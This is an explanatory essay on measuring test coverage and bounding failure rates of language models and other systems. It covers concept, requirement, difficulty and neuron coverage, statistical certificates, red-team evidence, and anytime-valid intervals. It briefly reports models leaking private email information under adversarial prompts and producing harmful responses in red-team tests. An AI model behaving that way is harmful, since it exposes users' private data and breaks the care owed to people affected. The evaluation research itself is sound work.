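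Bohacek and colleagues decided against text embeddings for two reasons. A gap in an embedding space from outside the model may not correspond to anything the model itself represents. The coordinates are also hard to interpret, which makes it hard to tell a benchmark designer what is missing. Both objections are reasonable, though the first matters less to a tester who wants to compare several models on the same measure. In either case, the geometry doesn't guarantee that a smaller radius exposes more failures, so a tester has to check this for the embedding in use by comparing test sets of equal size.

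### Concepts inside the model

In a preprint first released in December 2025, Bohacek and colleagues propose an alternative that takes its units from the model's internal states. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to represent the model's internal activity as a mixture of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Another program then gives each feature, or concept, a short description.

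Let $s_{c,i}$ be the activation of concept $c$ on benchmark item $i$, averaged over the item's tokens so that long items don't dominate. The coverage of concept $c$ by benchmark $b$, with items $D_b$ and concept dictionary $C$, is

$$\chi_{b,c} = \frac{\sum_{i \in D_b} s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c' \in C}\sum_{i \in D_b} s_{c',i}}$$

A value of 1 means the benchmark activates this concept as strongly as it activates its average concept. For a suite of benchmarks, the method averages these values and labels a concept missing if the average is practically zero.

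Using the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, this procedure found 314 concepts (1 per cent, according to the paper) missing from a suite of ten benchmarks. They included "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and the assistant's explanations of why it needs more information. Discussions of English Premier League football were among the best-covered concepts. Individually, all but one of the benchmarks missed at least 30 per cent of the dictionary. This figure overstates the problem, because many concepts are irrelevant to a given benchmark. A language model judged between 4.9 and 34.5 per cent of Llama's concepts relevant, depending on the benchmark.

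Some of the gaps the method found are convincing. For example, it identified compilation and computer security as badly underrepresented in SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and none of the twelve projects the benchmark draws on is a compiler or a security tool.

The evidence for the measure is more about its stability than its ability to find failures. Over 100 reruns, each with a random fifth of the items removed, coverage scores had a standard deviation of only 0.025. The researchers also removed the 100 items most closely tied to the model's best concepts, which lowered its median score across concepts by 0.6 per cent. Removing those tied to its worst concepts raised the median by 1.3 per cent, so the concepts are related to performance. Neither check compared the number of failures found with high-coverage and low-coverage test sets.

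A benchmark that covered every concept in the dictionary would still leave a good deal untested. If the model has no representation of a concept, the dictionary has no entry for it, so measuring coverage cannot reveal the gap. A benchmark can also activate a concept without testing it well. "Mathematical addition operator in calculations" was among the concepts on which Llama did worst, and a benchmark could presumably activate it thousands of times with sums that require no carrying. Bohacek and colleagues add that a low score on a concept may only mean that it occurs in hard questions.

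### Requirements in a prompt

If a system has a written specification, the units of coverage can be its requirements. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) applies this idea to programs that a language model writes from a prompt. The tests are run on the program, and a language model judges which tests go with which requirements.

The method first splits the prompt into requirements $R_1, \dots, R_n$, roughly one per sentence. For a test $T$, it then computes the entropy $H(T \mid R)$, a measure of how surprising the test is to a language model that has read the whole prompt. Next it artificially increases the weight that the model's attention mechanism gives to one requirement, written $R_i^+$, and computes the entropy again. The test covers $R_i$ if

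$$H(T \mid \dots R_i^+ \dots) - H(T \mid R) < \tau$$

for a threshold $\tau$ of zero or slightly below. The thought is that focusing on a relevant sentence should make the test less surprising, while focusing on an irrelevant one is a distraction. Coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers. The entropy of a long test is unreliable, so in practice the researchers ask the model whether the test follows from the requirements and use the probability of a single "yes" token. They tune $\tau$ on a few examples because changing the attention adds noise.

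One of their examples is a function that must return −1 if $n$ is greater than $m$, and otherwise average the whole numbers from $n$ to $m$, round the result and convert it to binary. A faulty program omits the check for whether $n$ is greater than $m$. Two ordinary tests run every line of this program, so statement coverage, the share of program lines that the tests execute, is 100 per cent even though the check is missing. Requirement coverage reveals the gap, because neither test exercises the requirement to return −1.

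Of the measures here, this one has the most direct evidence on finding faults. Tambon and colleagues took faulty programs that a random subset of the available tests had failed to catch, 88 from the benchmark HumanEval+ and 68 from LiveCodeBench. They then had a language model write more tests. In one arm, they gave the model the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked, and in the other, the faulty program with the unexecuted lines marked.

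| | Guided by requirements | Guided by program lines |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+: triggered the fault | 92.0% | 61.4% |
| HumanEval+: detected the fault | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| LiveCodeBench: triggered the fault | 76.5% | 51.5% |
| LiveCodeBench: detected the fault | 57.4% | 23.5% |

A test triggers a fault if the faulty and correct programs behave differently on it. To detect the fault, the test must also state the right expected answer, so that the correct program passes and the faulty one fails. The line-guided tests triggered 54 of the HumanEval+ faults but detected only 16, so much of the difference between the arms comes from the expected answers. A model that has just read a faulty program may well copy its mistake into the test. The whole requirement-guided procedure works better, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the coverage measure from the effect of showing the model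 the prompt instead of the buggy code.

A second analysis avoids this problem by controlling for test set size when relating coverage to fault detection. For sets of three tests, going from no requirement coverage to full coverage was associated with an increase in the probability of detection of 39 or 15 percentage points on HumanEval+ and 7 or 9 points on LiveCodeBench, depending on which model measured coverage. The increase was smaller for larger test sets.

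Full requirement coverage means one relevant test per requirement, but a single requirement can apply to a huge domain of inputs. For example, the specification of an adder is one sentence, so the single test 2 + 2 = 4 might count as covering it completely.

### Levels of difficulty

The cost of dimension disappears if the space has only one dimension. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, arrange the questions of a benchmark along a line from easiest to hardest. They estimate difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, chosen so that

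$$\Pr(\text{model } j \text{ answers } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

fits the observed results. After rescaling the difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and sorting them as $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(n)}$, with $z_{(0)}=0$ and $z_{(n+1)}=1$ at the ends, they define the maximum gap as

$$G = \max_{0 \le j \le n}\left(z_{(j+1)} - z_{(j)}\right)$$

This is close kin to the covering radius, since a question in the middle of a gap lies $G/2$ from the nearest tested difficulty.

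Suppose a new version of a model improves by at least a fixed amount on every question within a difficulty interval of width $w$. The paper proves that enough reruns of the benchmark are guaranteed to reveal the improvement exactly when $w$ is larger than $G$, because some question must then fall inside the interval. If $w$ is no larger than $G$, the whole improvement may fall inside the gap, and then no statistical test can detect it more often than it raises false alarms, however many times the evaluator reruns the benchmark. The same reasoning applies to a model that has got worse in one range of difficulty.

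Eight of the 25 benchmarks in the study had a gap of at least 0.10. The largest, 0.217, was in the 40-question mathematics set AMC23. Size doesn't fully explain the gaps, because the programming benchmark HumanEval has 164 questions and a gap of 0.165. On eight benchmarks, the researchers used a language model to rewrite existing questions to a target difficulty. Adding three of these questions per benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by between 21 and 39 per cent. This takes little effort, but the result shows only better coverage. The theorem links coverage to detecting a change, and the study concerns detecting improvement rather than finding failures.

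With only one dimension, two questions of equal difficulty count as interchangeable. A sum that Cascade gets wrong could sit at the same point on the line as one it gets right. Difficulty also comes from the results of other models, a dozen for most of these benchmarks, so an untested input has no position until several models have attempted it.

### Neurons

Neuron coverage applies the idea of statement coverage from software testing to the inside of a neural network. In the original version, introduced with the testing tool DeepXplore in 2017, a test set covers a neuron if at least one input drives its activation above a threshold. Some later versions take the range of activations each neuron had during training, divide it into sections, and count the sections that the tests reach, or count the neurons that go outside that range. Others measure how neurons vary together.

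Researchers hoped a test set that exercises more of the network would reveal more of its errors. Critics found that some versions of the coverage measure correlated little with model quality. The usual demonstration was also flawed. Researchers added adversarial examples (inputs altered to make the model fail) to a test set and observed that coverage rose, but adding any new inputs can raise coverage, whether or not they cause errors.

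Ren and colleagues designed their study of language models around this flaw. They started with 5,000 test items that a model classified correctly. They then added either 5,000 slightly altered copies that the model still got right or 5,000 altered copies that it got wrong, and compared the rise in coverage. They tested several versions of the measure on three kinds of language model, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2, which are all old by now. On average, the errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than the harmless alterations. In the decoder-only models, for example, the measure that counts neurons outside their normal range rose by 0.216 with harmless copies and by 0.221 with errors.

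Neuron coverage did better as a rough measure of variety. The researchers built test sets by making many small changes to a small subset of the original items, then checked whether these sets scored lower on coverage than the more varied original. For classification tasks, they did in 26 of 33 combinations of measure, setting and model. Using coverage to guide the generation of new tests increased the yield of adversarial examples only slightly. The paper gives the increase as 4.56 per cent in one place and 3.35 per cent in another.

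The main experiment included only errors produced by slightly altering items that the model got right, so it doesn't show whether neuron coverage responds more to quite different kinds of failure. But researchers had based their case for the measure on errors produced this way, and the comparison with harmless noise refutes that case.

Measuring which on/off combinations occur in groups of t neurons, called t-way neuron coverage, is finer but takes a lot of computation. A layer of 768 neurons has about 1.2 million such combinations for pairs and about 600 million for triples. Ren and colleagues left t-way coverage out of their experiments for this reason.

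### From covered domains to new ones

A developer whose test covers many domains will usually also want to make claims about domains it doesn't cover. Reynolds asks what could justify such claims, starting from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but these observations also fit the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue", which means green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Both hypotheses fit every emerald in the record but predict different colors for emeralds first examined from that date on, so we can't tell from the record alone which hypothesis to extend.

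Benchmark results can also fit more than one description of what a model does well. A model that scores well on legal questions may be good at legal reasoning, at answering legal questions when the relevant texts are supplied, or at recognising patterns from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every scored item, but they imply different results when a lawyer sends a request for which the model must find the current law itself. Adding more questions written under the same rule may never show which one is correct. Reynolds argues that adding several legal domains to the test doesn't establish how the model will do on a firm's own research tasks either, so evaluators need observations from those tasks.

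The same argument applies to adders. A tester could describe Cascade as "adds correctly" or as "adds correctly unless a carry runs through two further columns", and any record without such a sum fits both descriptions. Adding subtraction, multiplication and word problems would extend the test from one domain to four, but the results would still fit both descriptions unless some of the new items happened to involve that kind of carry.

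The best reply is that breadth is still evidence. A model that succeeds in twenty unlike domains has had twenty opportunities to fail, and each success makes any narrow explanation of its performance more contrived. It seems to warrant more trust than a model tested in a single domain. Reynolds's preprint allows for this. Besides direct sampling from the target, its sources of support for a wider claim include background knowledge, deliberate variation of features that might change the result, and replication across new kinds of case.

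Added domains help decide between the rival descriptions only if they vary the feature on which those descriptions disagree. If a test covers twenty legal subjects but supplies the texts for all of them, success is weak evidence that a model can find the texts itself. A test of three subjects could be better evidence if one of them required a live search. The reply therefore succeeds when the added domains vary the right feature, but the number of domains doesn't by itself show that they were chosen well.

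The law-firm example shows that defect rates can differ widely under a single label, even in a narrow domain. Reynolds supposes that the firm tests 200 requests of each eligible type and that lawyers review every memo. In these invented results, 1 of the 200 memos on termination clauses still has a serious defect after review, compared with 18 of the 200 on reasonable notice. Combining both types in a single cell for "Ontario employment law" would give a defect rate of 4.75 per cent, although the separate rates are 0.5 and 9 per cent.

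### Choosing a measure

Testers should choose coverage units based on the failures they have reason to expect. If engineers know the mechanism behind a failure, as with carries in arithmetic, a partition built around it can far outperform random testing. If a system has many settings and its faults tend to come from two or three of them interacting, t-way coverage is efficient. Requirement coverage suits systems with a detailed specification, especially when testers worry that something has been left out. Gaps in difficulty matter most to developers who use a benchmark to track progress. Concept coverage can remind benchmark designers of topics they forgot, provided a person checks that the missing concepts are relevant. There is little reason to use neuron coverage to find errors in language models.

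The choice of coverage measure depends partly on which models the tester can inspect. Concept and neuron coverage need the model's internal states. The entropy method needs an open model to make its measurements, but the program under test can be a black box. With any measure, the tester should fix the units of coverage before seeing the results, because it is easy to find a partition afterwards that the test set happens to cover. To show that a measure finds failures, testers should compare test sets of the same size, because larger ones tend to have both higher coverage and more failures.

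Coverage alone puts no limit on error, however well the measure is chosen. If the measure depends only on the inputs and the tests leave some of them out, an adder that is wrong on every untested pair can pass with the same 100 per cent coverage as a perfect one. Measures based on the model's internals have the same problem. In their experiment, Ren and colleagues reached 100 per cent neuron coverage of BERT at the lowest threshold with 5,000 correctly classified items, but they could make BERT misclassify items like these by changing the text slightly.

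## Bounding the failure rate under a stated input distribution

Unlike test coverage, random sampling can bound a system's failure rate under a stated input distribution. A few hundred test inputs drawn at random from that distribution can be enough. The bound requires no assumptions about how the system works, and it doesn't depend on the size of the domain.

### The procedure

1. Write the target distribution as a sampler, a program that produces one random input each time it runs. For the addition example, the sampler picks each of the two numbers uniformly from 0 to 9999.
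2. Fix the confidence level and the number of tests, $n$.
3. Run the sampler $n$ times, with each draw independent of the others, and give the inputs to the system.
4. Grade every output as right or wrong and count the failures, $k$.
5. Compute an upper bound on the failure rate from $n$ and $k$.

Correlated prompts break the third step and grader mistakes distort the fourth, so both can invalidate the bound.

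An input can be much larger than a single question. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), a preprint, samples whole windows of text, each 262,140 tokens long with about 43,700 events. A window passes only if the system reads every event in it correctly. The bound holds even if errors within a window depend on one another, because only the windows have to be independent.

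### When every test passes

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of passing all $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A system with a failure rate above $p_U$ has less than a 5 per cent chance of a run with no failures, so the procedure gives a falsely low bound at most 5 per cent of the time. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $np_U$ is close to $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. The bound is therefore roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

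If an adder passes all 1,000 random tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.299 per cent. This bound still allows about 299,000 failing pairs among the 10<sup>8</sup> and does not show which ones they are. An adder with 200,000 failing pairs would pass all 1,000 tests about 13.5 per cent of the time.

If a model made no errors on a thousand prompts drawn from a distribution over free text, the upper bound on its failure rate would also be 0.299 per cent, even though nobody could list every possible prompt. But the bound applies only to the distribution the prompts were drawn from, so a bound for uniformly random pairs of numbers doesn't apply to the accounts office, where the sums involve round thousands.

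### When some tests fail

The Clopper-Pearson method extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. The upper bound is now the failure rate at which seeing $k$ failures or fewer would have a 5 per cent chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

With $k = 0$, only the first term remains and the formula reduces to the one above.

| Failures in 1,000 tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
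|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.63% |
| 5 | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.69% |

A two-sided interval also gives a lower bound and allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. The method is conservative, meaning its true confidence level is at least the stated one.

If a tester plans the smallest possible test, a single failure is enough to defeat the intended claim. In the event-reading preprint, 299 windows with no failures give a lower bound of 99.003 per cent on the pass rate, just enough to claim 99 per cent. One failure lowers the bound to 98.4 per cent. To allow one failure and still claim 99 per cent, the tester needs 473 windows.

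### Certificates for language models

For language models, the hard part is usually the first step, writing down a distribution over prompts. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh did this for questions about a supplied text in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (AISTATS 2026). The details and figures here come from the April 2025 version of their preprint, *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (2024).

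The sampler works from a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things such as diseases or towns and whose arrows are relations such as "place of death". Each node has several alternative names and a short descriptive text. One of the two graphs, Wikidata5m, contains general knowledge from Wikipedia. To make a prompt from this graph, the sampler starts at a fixed node, picks a path length of two to five nodes with equal probability, and draws a random path of that length. A randomly chosen template turns the path into a question whose answer is the last node. The prompt also includes the descriptive texts of the nodes on the path and several answer options.

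A harder version shuffles these texts and adds distractors, which are texts about off-path nodes that the same relation also leads to. In an example about paracetamol overdose, the text on vomiting is a distractor. A model that follows the relation to the wrong node will lose the path to the answer.

Each starting node defines its own distribution, and Chaudhary and colleagues used 50 of them. For PrimeKG, a medical graph, they defined nine distributions by fixing the pattern of relations instead. One of these produces questions about which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with another. They drew 250 prompts from each distribution and computed two-sided 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probability of a correct answer. The table gives the average lower and upper bounds for six of the models, all of them old by now:

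| Model | Wikidata5m | Wikidata5m with distractors | PrimeKG | PrimeKG with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72–83% | 43–56% | 96–99% | 89–96% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 54–66% | 33–45% | 93–98% | 75–85% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 50–63% | 33–45% | 91–97% | 84–92% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 30–41% | 22–33% | 43–56% | 39–52% |

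Subtracting the bounds on accuracy from 100 per cent gives bounds on the failure rate. For GPT-4o on Wikidata5m with distractors, the lower bound averages 26 per cent and the upper bound 38 per cent. Even if a model answered all 250 prompts correctly, the upper bound would be 1.5 per cent, so a certificate based on 250 prompts cannot establish a failure rate below that.

The preprint compares these intervals with accuracy on a fixed set of 50 questions per distribution, without distractors or shuffling, and concludes that ordinary benchmarking inflates performance. The results don't support that conclusion well, because the fixed score falls inside the matching interval in 25 of the 26 comparisons. For example, GPT-4o scored 88 per cent on the fixed Wikidata5m questions, and its interval for prompts without distractors is 80 to 89 per cent. The large drop comes from adding distractors, which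 changes the target distribution. A fixed benchmark with distractors would presumably have shown it too.

The drop is clear on Wikidata5m, where the intervals with and without distractors overlap only for the smallest model. On PrimeKG, several overlap, including those for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each certificate behind the averages has its own 95 per cent confidence level, but a claim that all 50 hold at once needs a correction for multiple claims.

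The certified bounds depend on choices in the sampler. For example, it weights path lengths equally, which is meant to stop short paths from dominating, and another weighting could change the bounds for the same model. A hospital that wanted a certificate for its own questions would have to argue that its staff ask questions in roughly the proportions the sampler uses, or write another sampler.

The same group has applied the method to other properties. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) draws sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, and counts a set as a success if a bias detector finds no disparity among the responses. The paper describes its certificates as covering average-case behaviour, because the distributions do not consist of provably worst-case prompts.

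*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for writing such samplers. The language can also express the group's earlier certificates for harmful answers in conversations, where each draw is a sequence of related questions. Some of the results certify poor performance. With 95 per cent confidence, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave safe responses at most 10 per cent of the time in simulated right turns in the rain. The small model Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information under an adversarial distribution of prompts.

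Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed language models, because some failures are inevitable in such a large domain and current methods for verifying a network by analyzing its internals don't scale. The inevitability of some failures is a persuasive argument against a certificate that promises none, but it doesn't make the average failure rate the right quantity for every use.

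### How much a clean red-team result shows

In red-teaming, testers try to get a model to produce harmful output. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint from APIsec Research Labs, Kaur (2026) asks how much people should change their beliefs about a model when testers find no harmful output. Kaur claims no new mathematics and traces the basic bound to a 1983 paper on the rule of three.

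Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model has an elevated harm rate $p$. Under the second, it has an acceptable rate $rp$, where $r$ is usually one half. After $n$ independent trials without harm, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio of 0.5 halves them. To bring the ratio down to a threshold $\tau$, the tester needs

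$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln[(1-p)/(1-rp)]} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p(1-r)}$$

For $r = 0.5$, the numbers of clean trials are:

| What a clean result achieves | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Would occur less than 5% of the time at this harm rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
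| Cuts the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The figure of 299 comes from solving the zero-failure bound for the number of tests at a fixed harm rate. It doesn't involve the second hypothesis.

Kaur derives the threshold $\tau = 1/(LO_0)$, where $O_0$ is the prior odds and deploying an unsafe model is $L$ times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A regulator who starts at even odds and sets $L$ at 100 gets $\tau = 0.01$ and therefore needs the last row of the table.

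The testing budget determines the lowest harm rate that a clean result can address. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that, for rarer harms, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption, and cheap automatic grading could raise it, but ten times as many trials would reduce the lowest addressable rate only by a factor of ten.

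These numbers also depend on the choice of alternative. A model with half the harm rate is hard to distinguish from the original, so halving the odds at a 1 per cent harm rate takes 138 clean trials. If the alternative is a model that never produces the harm, $r$ is 0 and halving the odds takes only 69.

Kaur finds that a clean result can carry more evidence than a single observed failure. At a harm rate of 1 per cent and 520 trials, it carries about 1.4 times as much, though both results favour the safer hypothesis. The elevated rate would produce about five harmful outputs on average and the acceptable rate between two and three, so one failure is fewer than expected under either. At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, one failure does point towards danger, and it carries 1.7 times the evidence of a clean result.

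The analysis extends to skilled testers who adapt their attacks as they go. Each attempt then depends on the previous ones, so the whole campaign counts as one trial. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign would elicit harm from an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and from an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. A single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. If the campaign succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence of safety. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, a laboratory would have to run the campaign against a model known to have the harmful capability.

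Kaur also audited eight evaluation suites, using their actual sizes but assumed harm rates. These rates were based on published estimates, with 1 per cent for frontier models and 8 per cent for common kinds of harm. At 1 per cent, seven of the eight suites have more than the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of a false clean result below 5 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, none is large enough, and AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would give a false clean result 59.4 per cent of the time.

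Comparing two models is harder than bounding the harm rate of one. If the harm rate fell from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the suites would detect the improvement between 14.9 and 59.3 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

The audit shows that a test of a few hundred prompts cannot rule out harm rates around one in a thousand. It doesn't rank the suites by quality, because they measure different things. XSTest, for example, contributes 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too often.

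A bound on the failure rate for benchmark prompts doesn't carry over to ordinary use without a further argument, however large the sample. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attackers' prompts.

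A published count can also be ambiguous about what was sampled. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports unusually harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. This gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of prompts that produce such responses. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users.

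### Saving tests by partitioning

When a person has to grade each answer, testers want to reach a given precision with as few answers as possible. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to do this in the preprint *Cer-Eval* by dividing the test set into groups. They aim to estimate the average loss on a task to within a margin $\epsilon$ at a chosen confidence level. If they assume only that each loss lies between 0 and 1, the number of tests needed grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the margin takes about four times as many tests.

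Dividing test questions into groups helps when the model performs consistently within each group. Suppose half of a test set is arithmetic, which a model always gets right, and the other half is law, which it always gets wrong. The loss on a random question is 0 or 1 with equal chance, which gives the highest variance a right-or-wrong loss can have, but the loss doesn't vary within either group. Because the tester knows the size of each group, a few questions from each can give a precise weighted average.

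Nobody knows the best groups in advance, so Cer-Eval looks for them during the test:

1. Grade a few questions to start with.
2. Divide the whole test set into groups by predicting each question's loss from the most similar question already graded.
3. Compute the average loss and an error margin for each group.
4. Stop if the combined margin is small enough. Otherwise, grade a new question from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty, and return to step 2.

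With GPT-4o on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and the mathematics benchmark MATH, Cer-Eval needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer questions than the full test set to reach 1.5 times the full set's error margin. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a random sample planned for that wider margin would need only $1/1.5^2$, or 44 per cent, of the questions, which is a larger saving. Cer-Eval's advantage is that the tester can watch the results and stop when the margin is good enough. When the target was the full test set's own margin, Cer-Eval still saved 5 to 10 per cent of the questions.

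### Looking at the results before the test ends

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the tester computes the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Checking repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment makes errors more likely. Suppose a tester wants to certify that an adder's failure rate is below 1 per cent. The tester runs 299 tests and certifies the adder if it never fails. If it fails exactly once, the tester continues to 473 tests and certifies it if it doesn't fail again. Each rule is valid on its own, but an adder with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass 7.6 per cent of the time. A third chance, with two failures allowed in 628 tests, raises this to 9.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one wrong conclusion approaches one as the number of repeated evaluations grows.

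An anytime-valid interval avoids this problem because its confidence level holds at all sample sizes at once. Statisticians can build one from an e-process, which behaves like the money of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. It starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the hypothesis is true, the e-process has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the gambler stops, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

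For the adder, the tester can bet against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 1 per cent or more. Each right answer multiplies the winnings by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.2. If the failure rate is exactly 1 per cent, the average multiplier is

$$0.99 \times \frac{0.998}{0.99} + 0.01 \times 0.2 = 1$$

With a higher failure rate, the average is below 1. Winnings of 20 at any point therefore justify rejecting the hypothesis with 95 per cent confidence. A run with no failures reaches 20 after 373 tests, and a run with one failure after 574. The fixed plans needed 299 and 473, so being free to check the results at any time requires between a fifth and a quarter more tests.

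To get an interval instead of a single verdict, the tester runs a separate bet against each candidate failure rate and keeps the rates whose bets have not reached 20.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (*CELEUS*, ICML 2026) applied this idea to language-model tests and found a flaw in Cer-Eval. Cer-Eval's proof assumes fixed groups, but its algorithm chooses the groups using the same answers it uses to compute the interval. In a synthetic example built to expose the problem, Cer-Eval's nominal 95 per cent interval missed the true value 16.1 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent for CELEUS. The problem did not appear in Cer-Eval's own experiments, so the size of the error probably depends on the data.

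CELEUS starts from a pool of $N$ ungraded items and a cheap prediction $s_j$ of the loss on each, for example from a smaller model. At each round, it picks an item $i$ with probability $q_i$, favouring items on which the prediction is likely to be wrong, and learns the true loss $\ell_i$. It then computes

$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{graded}} \ell_j + \sum_{\text{ungraded}} s_j\right) + \frac{\ell_i - s_i}{N q_i}$$

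where the sums describe the pool just before the pick. The first part fills in the missing losses with predictions. The second part corrects the predictions using the new item. Dividing by $q_i$ compensates for the uneven selection, because an item with half the chance of selection gets twice the weight. Averaged over the possible picks, the correction equals the total error in the remaining predictions divided by $N$. So $\hat S$ equals the pool's average loss on average, even if the predictions are poor, and CELEUS can use it to place the bets.

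The pool is itself a sample from the target distribution, so CELEUS widens the interval to account for this. The amount of widening depends on the size of the pool, and grading more of its items doesn't reduce it. With the settings used in the experiments, a pool of fewer than about 3,500 items could never give an interval as narrow as the intended 5 percentage points.

On three benchmarks with pools of 68,000 to 128,000 items, CELEUS needed between 3,156 and 5,840 graded items, 54 to 62 per cent fewer than a standard e-process with uniform sampling. It reduces only the grading, because it runs the model on the whole pool beforehand. A tester who fixed the sample size in advance could get an equally narrow interval from about 2,950 random items using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages. CELEUS is therefore most useful to testers who cannot commit to a sample size or want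 to monitor results as they arrive.

Partitioning and e-processes make the estimate of an average more precise, but they do not show how the failures are distributed. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of written responses, Cer-Eval separated the questions the model answered well from those it answered badly, but used the split only to narrow the interval around the combined score.

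## Bounding error in every subgroup or environment

A bound on the failure rate under one distribution says little about small groups of inputs. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the inputs, its errors contribute $w_g\mu_g$ to the overall failure rate $\mu_P$, so

$$\mu_g \le \frac{\mu_P}{w_g}$$

An overall error bound of 1 per cent therefore limits error to 5 per cent in a group that makes up a fifth of the inputs. In a group that makes up 1 per cent of the inputs, the system could fail every time. An adder that passes 1,000 random tests has an overall bound of 0.299 per cent, but its error could still be as high as 66 per cent in the task that Cascade always fails, which makes up 0.45 per cent of all pairs.

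Overall guarantees do hide differences between groups in practice. The preprint *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared two ways of saving computation while limiting the loss of performance. On three reasoning benchmarks, the method with only an overall guarantee exceeded the target loss within some categories of question. A version that controlled each group separately kept the loss below the target.

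To bound the worst-group error, the evaluator first has to specify the groups. These can be parts of the domain, such as the 18 addition tasks, or environments with their own input distributions, such as one customer's invoices.

### Testing each group separately

The direct method draws a sample from each group and widens the confidence intervals so that they all hold at once. The preprint *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) sets out the standard calculation. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from $n$ right-or-wrong results is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Adding up this probability over $m$ groups and setting the total to $\delta$ gives the number of tests per group:

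$$n = \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For the 18 addition tasks, a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence require 1,316 tests per task, or 23,688 in total. A single task would need 738. The correction less than doubles the number of tests per task because $m$ appears inside a logarithm, and most of the total comes from having 18 tasks to test.

An evaluator who only wants an upper bound on the worst-group error can skip the correction. The largest of 18 uncorrected 95 per cent upper bounds is at least as high as the bound for the worst group, which is too low at most 5 per cent of the time. So 299 error-free tests in each task, 5,382 in total, are enough to certify that no task has an error above 1 per cent. The evaluator does need the correction to quote a different bound for each group, or to put both a lower and an upper bound on the worst-group error, since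 the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

Both calculations assume the tester can sample from a chosen group. With uniformly random pairs, the tester would need about 66,000 draws on average to collect 299 from Cascade's failing task.

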